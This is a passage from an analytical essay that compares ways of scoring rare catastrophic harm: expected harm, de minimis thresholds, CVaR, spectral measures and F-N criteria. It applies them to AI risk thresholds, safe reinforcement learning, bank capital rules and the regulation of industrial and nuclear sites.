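Rejecting probability-weighted averages does not easily avoid the conclusion that a tiny chance of enormous harm can be worse than a smaller harm that is certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades, each of which multiplies the promised years of happy life by ten and cuts their probability by 0.1%. The same argument works for suffering. A 0.999 probability of ten years of suffering seems worse than one certain year, a probability of about 0.998 of a hundred years seems worse still, and so on. After 50,000 steps the probability is below one in 10²¹, and if "worse than" is transitive, this tiny chance of suffering is worse than the certain year.

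Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts that conclusion and timid if it rejects one of the steps, because a timid theory at some point lets a very slight reduction in probability outweigh any increase in suffering, however large. The remaining option is to deny transitivity. A theory that ranks prospects by expected value is reckless about harm exactly when its scale of badness has no limit.

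One reply is therefore to use a bounded scale. For example, an analyst could score L deaths as L/(1 + L/1,000,000), which never reaches a million. Ten thousand deaths then score about 9,900, so the scores of moderate disasters hardly change, and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody adds 0.001 to expected harm instead of 8. But the death of all eight billion people scores only twice as much as the death of one million, and the last four billion deaths add about as much as the first 125. The bounded scale, much like the cap, therefore barely distinguishes among the largest disasters. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, since an additional year of bad life doesn't seem to become less bad because there have been many others.

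Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities, a rule risk analysts call the de minimis principle. With a threshold of one in 10,000, plan D's score falls to zero and D looks safer than A. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the possibilities. A plan might be certain to kill one of ten million people, each equally at risk. If the analyst ignores chances below one in a million and considers each person separately, every one-in-ten-million risk is ignored and the certain death disappears from the calculation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that the principle either recommends ignoring risks like this or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), they argue that problems arise whether one applies the threshold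 to risks separately or together.

The principle also fails when two plans differ only in an outcome below the threshold, because it treats them as equally good even if one is better in that outcome. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, examine the principle from the viewpoint of risk analysts, who commonly use it, and defend it as helpful in practice. It does save analysts from studying endless trivial hazards. That is a reason to use it when deciding what to investigate, but a poor reason to leave a possible catastrophe out of the score once someone has identified it.

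*Exceeding Expectations* proposes starting from stochastic dominance instead. One plan dominates another if it is no more likely to reach any given level of harm and less likely to reach at least one. The choice of scale doesn't affect this comparison. Applied directly to the five plans, stochastic dominance ranks six of the ten pairs, for instance putting A ahead of B and D ahead of E. It can't rank C against D, because C is more likely to cause some harm and D is more likely to cause a great deal.

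Some philosophers conclude that recklessness, or something close to it, is less bad than the alternatives. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it brings severe problems, including rankings that depend on remote events the choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the opposing intuitions in full generality without giving up very plausible principles. As a precaution, a verifier of AI plans can publish how much of a plan's expected harm comes from each range of probability without settling this debate. Stakeholders could then see whether a score of 10 came from a plausible industrial accident or from a scenario with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that no evidence could support.

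### Expected harm in AI risk thresholds

AI companies often use capability thresholds, which specify what a system must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds, which state directly what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable, to help set these. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, estimate which capabilities would push the risk above it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. A common unit such as expected deaths would help a regulator hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. But the estimates are unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them low, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

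Expected harm has since become more central to this work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes six steps for producing forecasts, such as expected annual damage of more than $1 billion, that a regulator can compare with a threshold and later check against recorded losses. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as their basic measure for AI misuse. They credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending it, but that earlier paper presents expected value only as one possible form of threshold. It notes that regulators more commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for fatalities.

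For each type of attack j, the formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where N_j is the number of attempts a year, P_j the probability that an attempt succeeds and h_j the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. Expected harms add, so the total is the sum over all types of attack. A further multiplier represents how easily attackers can get access to the AI.

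The cyber calculation starts from an estimated $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten types of attack and ask what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 additional attempts a year, a 60% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which gives $12 billion a year. The success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in six of ten trials. Multiplying estimated probabilities for the separate stages of such an attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold difference.

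Public access adds a total of $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, simple malware and ransomware against small businesses. A successful compromise of national importance would cause $10 billion of damage, but the paper's assumptions imply only 0.24 additional attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so these attacks add about $2.4 million to the total. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with SB-53's billion-dollar threshold, but they acknowledge that the threshold applies to a single incident and that most of their total comes from events far too small to meet it.

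They also acknowledge that they chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of common crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding. The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Even with a baseline of only $100 billion, public access adds $13.6 billion a year, so the claim that it adds more than a billion dollars is fairly robust within the model. The safeguard trigger they propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures, since it applies to any model that can complete the simulated attack at a rate reliably above zero.

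For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to put a number on expected harm. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical casualty count. Experts can estimate each stage, from choosing an agent to delivering it, but there is no record of attacks to check the result against. Existing tests of AI models mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles to an attack are still physical materials and practical skill. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm altogether, because there is no precedent from which to model the possible harms. They instead propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

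### The average in safe reinforcement learning

The tie between C and D arises in practice when researchers train AI systems under expected-cost limits. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such a limit treats infrequent severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps as a share of a run's length. This distinguishes a robot that stays in a danger zone for eight steps from one that makes several brief visits at a similar total cost. However, duration is only a rough guide to severity, since a fatal collision may take a single step.

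*SteinGate* (2026) notes that a system can meet a limit on average despite rare catastrophic failures, because many safe runs bring the average down. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a budget of 25. A policy that has zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within the budget, although one run in ten costs four times the budget. They tested five standard training methods on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

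Those figures are weaker evidence against the average than they first appear. In eight of the nine combinations of method and task that Tetteh and Fleming report, the average cost was well over the limit of 25, so a correctly enforced limit on expected cost would have rejected those policies anyway. In the ninth, the average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. A trained system can therefore stay under the limit on average and still have very costly runs, although this one earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best policies on the same task.

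*BCPPO* (2026) makes the same criticism but keeps the limit on mean cost, adding a penalty where several separately trained estimates of the cost disagree. Part of the difficulty comes from how these simulations measure cost, typically as one unit for each unsafe step. A designer could give a fatal collision a much higher cost than a brush against a barrier, and the average would then reflect the difference. But even with accurate costs, C and D would still have the same average. To separate them while still using an average, the designer would have to count ten thousand units of harm as more than ten thousand times as bad as one unit. Expected disutility, which the risk researchers Evans and Verlander favour, would allow this.

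## Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction, so it can distinguish plans C and D without changing the scale of harm. Banking regulators call it expected shortfall.

Suppose an analyst lists 100,000 equally likely versions of the year under each plan and sorts each list from most to least harmful. A plan's 1% CVaR is the average harm in its worst 1,000 versions.

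| Plan | The worst 1,000 years | Total harm in them | 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with 1 unit, 900 with none | 100 | 0.1 |
| B | 100 with 10,000 units, 900 with none | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 with 1 unit | 1,000 | 1 |
| D | 1 with 10,000 units, 999 with none | 10,000 | 10 |
| E | 900 with 10 units, 90 with 100, 9 with 1,000, 1 with 10,000 | 37,000 | 37 |

C and D have the same expected harm, but D's 1% CVaR is ten times C's. All of D's harm falls within the worst 1,000 years, while nine-tenths of C's harmful years fall outside them and are not counted. A limit of 5 units on the 1% CVaR would admit C and reject D, the opposite of the result under a 1% probability cap.

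A common definition of CVaR, the average harm given that harm is at least the VaR, fails when harm jumps from one value to another, as it does in these plans. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses this definition before giving a more general formula. The definition works if harm varies continuously, because exactly 1% of outcomes then lie at or above the 99% VaR. But plan B's 99% VaR is zero and harm is never negative, so the definition averages over every year and gives B's expected harm of 10. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above the VaR gives 10,000 for both B and D, even though D's disaster is a hundred times less likely.

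Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, solve this by splitting the outcomes that sit exactly at the VaR, so that only enough of them enter the tail to fill it. For a worst fraction α, with VaR taken at level 1−α,

CVaR_α(L) = w × VaR + (1 − w) × E[L, given L > VaR]

where w = [α − P(L > VaR)] / α is the share of the tail that outcomes exactly at the VaR occupy. For plan B, w is 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. For plan E, outcomes above the VaR of 1 already make up exactly 1% of the total, so w is zero. Plan C never causes more harm than its VaR of 1, so its CVaR is also 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that this version is coherent, a set of consistency conditions that matter when an analyst combines risks, while the two simpler averages are not.

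### The minimization formula

An analyst can also find CVaR without knowing the VaR beforehand. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) derived the following formula for smooth distributions, and their 2002 article proves it for distributions with jumps:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] }

Here t is a trial threshold. The expression max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which harm exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't, and E averages this excess over all outcomes. Dividing by α gives an average over the worst fraction alone. The threshold t can be thought of as a reserve that costs 1 per unit, with a charge of 1/α (100 when α = 1%) for each expected unit of harm beyond the reserve.

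Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(L > t)/α times that amount from the second. The sum therefore falls as long as harm exceeds t with a probability greater than α, so the minimum occurs at the VaR. For plan C, t = 0 gives 0 + 100 × 0.1 = 10, t = 1 gives 1 + 0 = 1, and t = 2 gives 2, so the minimum is 1, as in the table. For plan E, any t between 1 and 10 gives 37, because harm exceeds every such t with a probability of exactly 1%.

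The formula is useful mainly because an optimizer can search for the best plan and the best t together. If harm is a convex function of the planner's decisions, meaning that a weighted average of two decisions never does more harm than the same weighted average of their harms, the combined problem is also convex, and any local minimum is a global one. If there are finitely many scenarios and harm is linear in the decisions, linear programming can solve it. VaR cannot be optimized this way, and Rockafellar and Uryasev describe its behaviour in optimization as potentially quite bad.

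### Choosing the worst fraction

CVaR at 100% is expected harm. As the fraction shrinks, CVaR rises towards the largest harm the plan can cause.

| Plan | Worst 100% | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Worst 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| E | 0.46 | 4.6 | 37 | 280 | 10,000 |

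C and D remain tied until the fraction falls below 10%. In the last column, B, D and E all score 10,000, although the disaster is a hundred times more likely under B than under D or E. A and C also tie in that column. With a very small fraction, conditional value-at-risk is therefore almost as insensitive to probability as a probability cap is to severity.

Changing the fraction makes or breaks ties among these five plans but never reverses their order. It could reverse the order of C and D if C caused two units of harm instead of one. C's expected harm would then be 0.2, twice that of D, but its 1% CVaR would be 2, a fifth of D's. The order would change at a fraction of 5%. A developer with a plan like D would prefer a regulator to set the fraction above 5%, and the choice of fraction can't be settled mathematically.

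CVaR at least responds smoothly to this choice. Plan B's VaR is zero at the 99.9% level and 10,000 at the 99.91% level, so a tiny change in the level can move it from the best possible score to the worst. Its CVaR rises only from about 9,091 for the worst 0.11% of outcomes to 10,000 for the worst 0.1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes continuously with the chosen level, and they consider VaR's jumps a serious defect in a measure used to manage enormous sums of money.

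### Harm outside the tail and within it

The 1% CVaR does not measure how often harm occurs outside the worst 1%. If an engineer eliminated plan E's one-unit harms, E would pass a 1% probability cap, but its CVaR would stay at 37. It would also stay at 37 if the chance of a one-unit harm rose from 0.09 to 0.99, so that some harm occurred every year, although expected harm would rise from 0.46 to 1.36. A CVaR limit therefore does not require an optimizer to prevent frequent small injuries once the worst 1% consists of larger ones. A limit of 10 would even allow a plan that causes ten units of harm every year, a hundred times D's expected harm. Adding a separate limit on expected harm would remove much of this problem.

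Within the tail, CVaR is an ordinary average, so it also does not distinguish between spreads of harm that have the same average. A plan with a 1% chance of causing ten units has a 1% CVaR of 10, the same as D. The kind of tie that existed between C and D therefore still occurs, but among rarer events.

This follows from a simple identity. If a plan's chance of causing any harm is at most α, all its harm lies within the worst α of outcomes, and

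CVaR_α(L) = E[L] / α

Plans A, B and D therefore each have a 1% CVaR of 100 times their expected harm. If a verifier already enforces a 1% probability cap, adding a limit of d on the 1% CVaR only limits expected harm to d/100. CVaR adds information beyond expected harm only for plans that cause harm more often than the chosen fraction. For a plan whose only danger is a rare catastrophe, an analyst would need to choose a fraction smaller than the catastrophe's probability, and then estimate the average harm in that even rarer set of outcomes.

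The identity also means that CVaR has the same problem with tiny probabilities as expected harm, but magnified. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people gives an otherwise harmless plan an expected harm of 8 deaths and a 1% CVaR of 800 deaths. If expected harm is infinite, so is CVaR at every fraction.

### Spectral measures

Spectral risk measures deal with the indifference inside the tail by giving progressively more weight to worse outcomes. A spectral measure has the form

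M(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) × VaR_p(L) dp

where p runs from the mildest outcomes at 0 to the worst at 1, VaR_p(L) is the harm at that rank, and φ(p) is the weight it receives. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls φ the risk aversion function and gives necessary and sufficient conditions on it for the measure to be coherent. As GlobalCapital's *Beyond VaR & Expected Shortfall* explains them, the weights must be positive, add up to one and rise towards the worst outcomes. The general theory also allows zero weights and flat stretches. Expected harm has φ = 1 throughout, while CVaR has φ = 0 up to 1−α and then 1/α.

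An alternative weighting that rises steadily is φ(p) = 1/(2√(1−p)). A plan that can cause only one amount of harm then scores that amount times the square root of its probability. D scores 10,000 × √0.00001, or about 32, while the plan with a 1% chance of ten units scores 1. The other scores are about 0.03 for A, 316 for B, 0.3 for C and 42 for E. D's score is 100 times C's, and E's one-unit harms still add a little to its score.

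The choice of φ is harder to defend than the general idea. Acerbi presents it as expressing an investor's own attitude to risk, which leaves open whose attitude should apply when the plan endangers other people. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) compares weightings based on exponential and power utility functions, both standard. It finds that the exponential function gives measures that behave intuitively, but the power function can give measures with perverse properties.

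Exponential weighting also has a weakness when harms are very rare, because its weight reaches a finite maximum at the worst outcome and is almost constant just below it. With φ(p) proportional to e^(100p), D scores about 9.995, and a plan with a tenth of D's harm and ten times its probability scores about 9.95. Both scores are close to 100 times the plan's expected harm, so the two plans are nearly tied again. Only a weighting that rises without limit, like the square-root example, avoids this for arbitrarily rare events, but it makes the score depend even more on the outcomes analysts know least about.

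Spectral measures also weight each outcome by its rank among the plan's own outcomes, and the number of victims affects the score only proportionally. A plan certain to cause 10,000 units of harm scores 10,000 under every spectral measure, including expected harm. Someone who considers a large disaster disproportionately bad, even when it is certain, would have to change the scale used to measure harm.

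### CVaR as a substitute for a probability cap

Engineers often use CVaR even when the requirement itself is a cap. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) explain why chance constraints are often so hard to optimize. The set of plans that satisfy a chance constraint may not be convex, and simulation may be the only way to check whether a plan satisfies it, which takes too much computation when the permitted probability is small. Another approach is to draw random scenarios and require a plan to be safe in all of them. For a problem with 200 decision variables and a 1% cap, the guarantee that Nemirovski and Shapiro cite requires 285,063 scenarios for 99% confidence that the plan meets the cap.

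Their alternative uses a signed safety margin F instead of a harm that is never negative. F is positive if the plan crosses a boundary and zero or negative if it stays within it. A robot that crosses a line by two metres has F = 2, and one that stops half a metre short has F = −0.5. The cap is P(F > 0) ≤ α, and the substitute is

CVaR_α(F) ≤ 0

Any plan that meets the CVaR limit also meets the cap. For any positive t, max(1 + F/t, 0) is at least 1 when F is positive and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of a violation. *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, calls this a Markov bound. The cap therefore holds if some t makes the average α or less, and such a t exists exactly when the CVaR limit is met. Nemirovski and Shapiro also show that no other convex function used in this way gives a tighter approximation. *Distributionally Robust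 Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) uses CVaR in place of a probability of failure in engineering design.

The CVaR test is stricter than the probability cap, and it accounts for how deep a crossing is. Suppose a robot crosses the line by two metres in 0.5% of runs and stops half a metre short in the rest. It meets a 1% cap, but its worst 1% of runs end an average of (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 metres past the line, so it fails the CVaR test. If it crossed by only 0.3 metres, the average would be 0.1 metres short of the line and it would pass. However, a robot that crossed by two metres in 0.5% of runs and stopped two metres short in the others would also pass, because its wide clearance in the safe runs would offset the deep crossings. This offsetting is harmless if the aim is only to enforce the cap, but it makes no sense as a judgement about injuries, because missing one person by a wide margin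 does not help another whom the robot hits.

Because harm L is never negative, requiring CVaR_α(L) ≤ 0 would forbid any chance of a violation. A positive limit CVaR_α(L) ≤ d guarantees that harm exceeds d with a probability of at most α, because the VaR is never larger than the CVaR. It doesn't cap the overall probability of a violation. Plan C, for example, has a 1% CVaR of only 1 but causes harm in one year out of ten.

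### The change in bank regulation

Banks have used both kinds of measure to decide how much capital they need against trading losses. In January 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, announced that its rules would move from VaR to expected shortfall. According to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a guide for risk managers, the change was from ten-day VaR at 99% to expected shortfall at 97.5%, which covers the worst 2.5% of cases. The Basel Committee's final standard of 2019, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall as the basis for banks' internal models. The current text from the Bank for International Settlements requires banks to calculate expected shortfall every day for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses internal models.

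The Committee said it chose expected shortfall to capture tail risk prudently and so keep banks adequately capitalized during severe market stress. According to AnalystPrep, critics thought the old measure gave banks no incentive to monitor tail losses. The Committee also replaced the single ten-day horizon with several horizons, because some assets take longer to sell in a crisis. The new capital requirements therefore reflect more than the change of risk measure.

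For normally distributed losses with an average of zero, the 99% VaR (about 2.33 standard deviations) and the 97.5% expected shortfall (about 2.34) are nearly equal. They differ greatly only when extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution, or when losses jump. Plan B is an extreme case, with a 99% VaR of zero and a 97.5% expected shortfall of 400.

The banking example is good evidence that a large, heavily regulated industry can routinely calculate a tail average. It is weaker evidence for using that average as a safety limit. A bank with a high expected shortfall can usually hold more capital and continue trading, because capital absorbs financial losses, but it can't undo an injury. Banks also get new market data every day, while an AI developer may have no record of the outcomes in the tail.

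### Tail limits in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers who train AI systems under safety limits have mostly constrained average cost, and most work on tail risk has used CVaR. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) introduced CPPO, which trains a policy while adjusting a penalty to keep CVaR below a threshold. On simulated control tasks, CPPO earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and was more robust to disturbances to the system's movements and observations.

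In *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) return to limiting VaR, arguing that it represents risk more directly where failure is absolute, such as when a battery runs flat. This is reasonable because averaging over severities adds little when all failures are equally severe. The usual way to train a system under such a limit is to give it a signal of 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, but then it learns nothing about safety until it has failed several times.

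Their method avoids this by using Cantelli's inequality, also known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. If total cost in a run has mean μ and variance σ², and μ is below a threshold ρ, then

P(cost ≥ ρ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ρ − μ)²)

whatever the distribution, provided the variance is finite. Training keeps the right-hand side at or below the permitted probability ε. The system can estimate the mean and variance from ordinary runs, without ever reaching the threshold. If the mean rises above the threshold, the inequality no longer applies, and the method temporarily limits average cost until the mean is low enough again.

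The bound is stricter than a CVaR limit at the same threshold, which is stricter than the VaR limit. For plan B and a threshold of 5,000, the bound is about 0.004, four times the true probability of 0.001. If B's disaster caused 100,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, the true probability would stay the same but the bound would rise to about 0.29. A developer who used the bound to enforce a 1% cap would then reject the plan because of its severity, even though the cap does not depend on severity.

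Tangri and Calliess tested the new method in two simulated environments, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of tiles. A deep snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which has a 10% chance of happening, so its average cost is 1.5. The method that limits average cost took the icy route, as did one with no safety limit. CPPO and the new method had to keep the 95th percentile of total cost below 15, a limit that two slips would exceed. CPPO met the limit on average but still had violations, and only the new method switched entirely to snow.

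In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot had to move quickly without exhausting its battery in more than 10% of runs. With a large battery, which let training start from safe behaviour, the new method never exhausted the battery, unlike the other methods. The paper's claim of zero violations during training comes from this result. With a battery a tenth of the size, training started from unsafe behaviour. Only the new method then brought battery use under control while earning a competitive reward. CPPO and the method with a limit on average cost struggled to earn reward while staying safe.

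These experiments don't show that VaR is a safer measure than CVaR. CPPO and the new method differ in how they update the policy as well as in what they constrain. A policy that satisfied CPPO's CVaR limit would also satisfy the VaR limit at the same threshold, so CPPO's violations occur because it fails to enforce its limit. Much of the new method's caution comes from the variance in Cantelli's bound, which heavily penalizes costly runs. A spectral limit could use similar training methods, for instance by combining CVaR terms for several fractions, each with its own threshold t. Training would need to include enough of the worst runs, real or simulated, to estimate the terms with the smallest fractions.

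## Frequency–consequence criteria for societal risk

A regulator can restrict severe outcomes by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen, without averaging over the tail of the loss distribution. Engineers have proposed such limits for nuclear reactors since the 1960s, and several governments now use them for chemical plants and dams. The limits apply to societal risk, meaning how many people an accident could kill and how often. Regulators usually set a separate limit on individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies.

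### Building and reading an F-N curve

An analyst lists possible accidents and estimates the yearly frequency f and number of deaths for each. The analyst then adds up the frequencies, starting from the deadliest accident (Evans and Høj, 2023, *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*). The running total F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If one unit of harm is one death, plan E gives these figures.

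| Deaths, N | Frequency of exactly N deaths, f | Frequency of N or more deaths, F |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The last column is the frequency counterpart of the exceedance probability P(L ≥ N). The two are almost equal for rare events, although a frequency can be greater than 1. The curve is flat between the listed sizes. For example, no accident under plan E kills between two and nine people, so F(2) is 0.01, the same as F(10). The sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + ... is the expected number of deaths, because an accident that kills n people contributes its frequency to n of the terms. For plan E the sum is 0.46, as before.

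Analysts draw the curve on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The usual criterion F ≤ k/N^a then becomes a straight line, because

log F ≤ log k − a × log N

The anchor point k is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The steepness a determines how fast the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. With a slope of −1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 they must be a hundred times rarer. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* adds that the sloping part of a line may end at a cut-off, either a number of deaths or a frequency.

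Many regulators draw two lines, treating a risk above the upper line as unacceptable and one below the lower line as broadly acceptable. Between the lines, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in Britain means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested disproportion factor of up to ten. A measure expected to prevent 0.1 deaths over the life of a plant would thus be worth £165,000, but an operator close to the upper line might have to spend up to £1.65 million on it.

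A plan meets the criterion only if its curve stays on or below the line at every N. The line therefore sets a separate probability cap for each level of severity, or equivalently a value-at-risk limit at each level of confidence. If a is zero, the line is flat and every cap equals k. Since F(N) can't exceed F(1), a plan that meets the cap for one death then meets all the others, so a flat line is equivalent to a single probability cap.

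### From Farmer's line to national rules

The idea goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British engineer who presented a new approach to siting nuclear reactors at a 1967 conference. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) reports that Farmer proposed a target of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year and a limit line for individual accidents. He measured an accident's severity by how many curies of radioactive iodine-131 it would release. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) notes that Farmer first drew a line with a slope of −1 and then made it steeper. The final line had a slope of −1.5, so a release a hundred times larger had to be a thousand times rarer. Later British papers went back to a slope of −1.

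Farmer's line applied to each accident separately, so the result could depend on how finely an analyst divided the possibilities. An accident with a frequency just above the line could be split into ten variants, perhaps by wind direction, and each would fall well below it although nothing at the reactor had changed. In 1978 a Canadian working group addressed this by proposing that applicants add up the frequencies of all events within each range of radiation dose. An F-N curve goes further by giving the total frequency of all events at or above each level of consequence. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, also warned that people misread a boundary like Farmer's as a probability density, which describes how likely accidents of each size are. The boundary only shows which risks people would reject.

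In the late 1970s, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority set out limits in terms of deaths instead of radioactive releases. He suggested that the total risk from Britain's reactors should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, and he allotted each reactor a hundredth of that total, assuming 100 reactors. A second curve, for delayed deaths, mainly from cancer, allowed thirty times as much risk. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen, writing in 1975, did not want stricter frequency limits for larger accidents because he thought compliance would be difficult to demonstrate or even achieve. He would have kept the same limit for a possible catastrophe but required much greater confidence that the plant met it.

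Britain's current test comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on Canvey Island, a group of installations on the Thames whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criteria may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Its web page for the document, updated in July 2024, still presents it as an account of how HSE makes decisions.

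The published test fixes only one point, so on its own it is a probability cap with a threshold at 50 deaths. Plans A, C and D pass it, and B and E fail. The inspectors' guidance extended the point into a line with a slope of −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the criterion becomes F ≤ 0.01/N, which only plan A meets. Plan D fails it because the line allows an accident with 10,000 deaths only once in a million years.

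The Netherlands chose a steeper slope of −2. For industrial sites, TU Delft gives the Dutch line as F ≤ 0.001/N², which allows accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and accidents with a hundred or more at most once in ten million. For the transport of dangerous substances, the rule in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2012), draws a line with the same slope through yearly chances of 10⁻⁴ for ten or more deaths, 10⁻⁶ for a hundred and 10⁻⁸ for a thousand. Staatsblad (2013), the official law journal, repeats the definition.

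Neither line was a strict legal limit. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, a guide from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes the value for "group risk" as an orientation rather than a hard norm. Under the newer Environment Act, authorities must still take account of the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. They can do this by calculating the group risk or by using designated "attention areas" around the hazard.

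Hong Kong introduced interim guidelines in 1988 and formally adopted them in 1993, according to *The Environment*, an account of government policy. The Hong Kong Planning Department's current guidelines have two sloping lines with an ALARP band between them, and a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths to prevent larger disasters. The cut-off extends down to a frequency of one in a billion years, so it excludes plans B, D and E whatever the slope of the lines.

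Hong Kong also limits individual risk near a hazardous installation to one in 100,000 a year. If 10,000 people share the risk equally, Plans C and D both just meet this limit, so only the societal criterion distinguishes them.

Dam regulators use similar charts. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower and dams journal, calls F-N charts the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions. The US Bureau of Reclamation instead uses f-N charts, in which the small f conventionally means the frequency of an event rather than a running total. The difference can be large for a dam that could fail in many ways. Ten kinds of failure, each with a frequency of 0.0001 and about a hundred deaths, appear as ten points at 0.0001 on an f-N chart, but they raise an F-N curve to 0.001. An analyst using the f-N chart would also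 need to plot the failures' combined frequency to avoid the problem with Farmer's line.

### The five plans against two lines

Evans and Høj divide F(N) by the permitted frequency at each N and call the highest result the system's intolerability. A system passes if its intolerability is at most 1. The table gives intolerability for two lines, F ≤ 0.1/N and F ≤ 0.1/N². Both are more lenient than the British and Dutch lines, under which most of the five plans would fail.

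| Plan | Expected deaths a year | Intolerability, slope −1 | Intolerability, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | 0.46 | 1 | 10,000 |

Plan B fails under the line with a slope of −1, and the other four plans pass. This is a clear improvement on the 1% probability cap, under which B passed and C failed. Only A and C pass under the steeper line. Plan D fails by a factor of 10,000, because its disaster is expected once in 100,000 years and the line allows it only once in a billion years.

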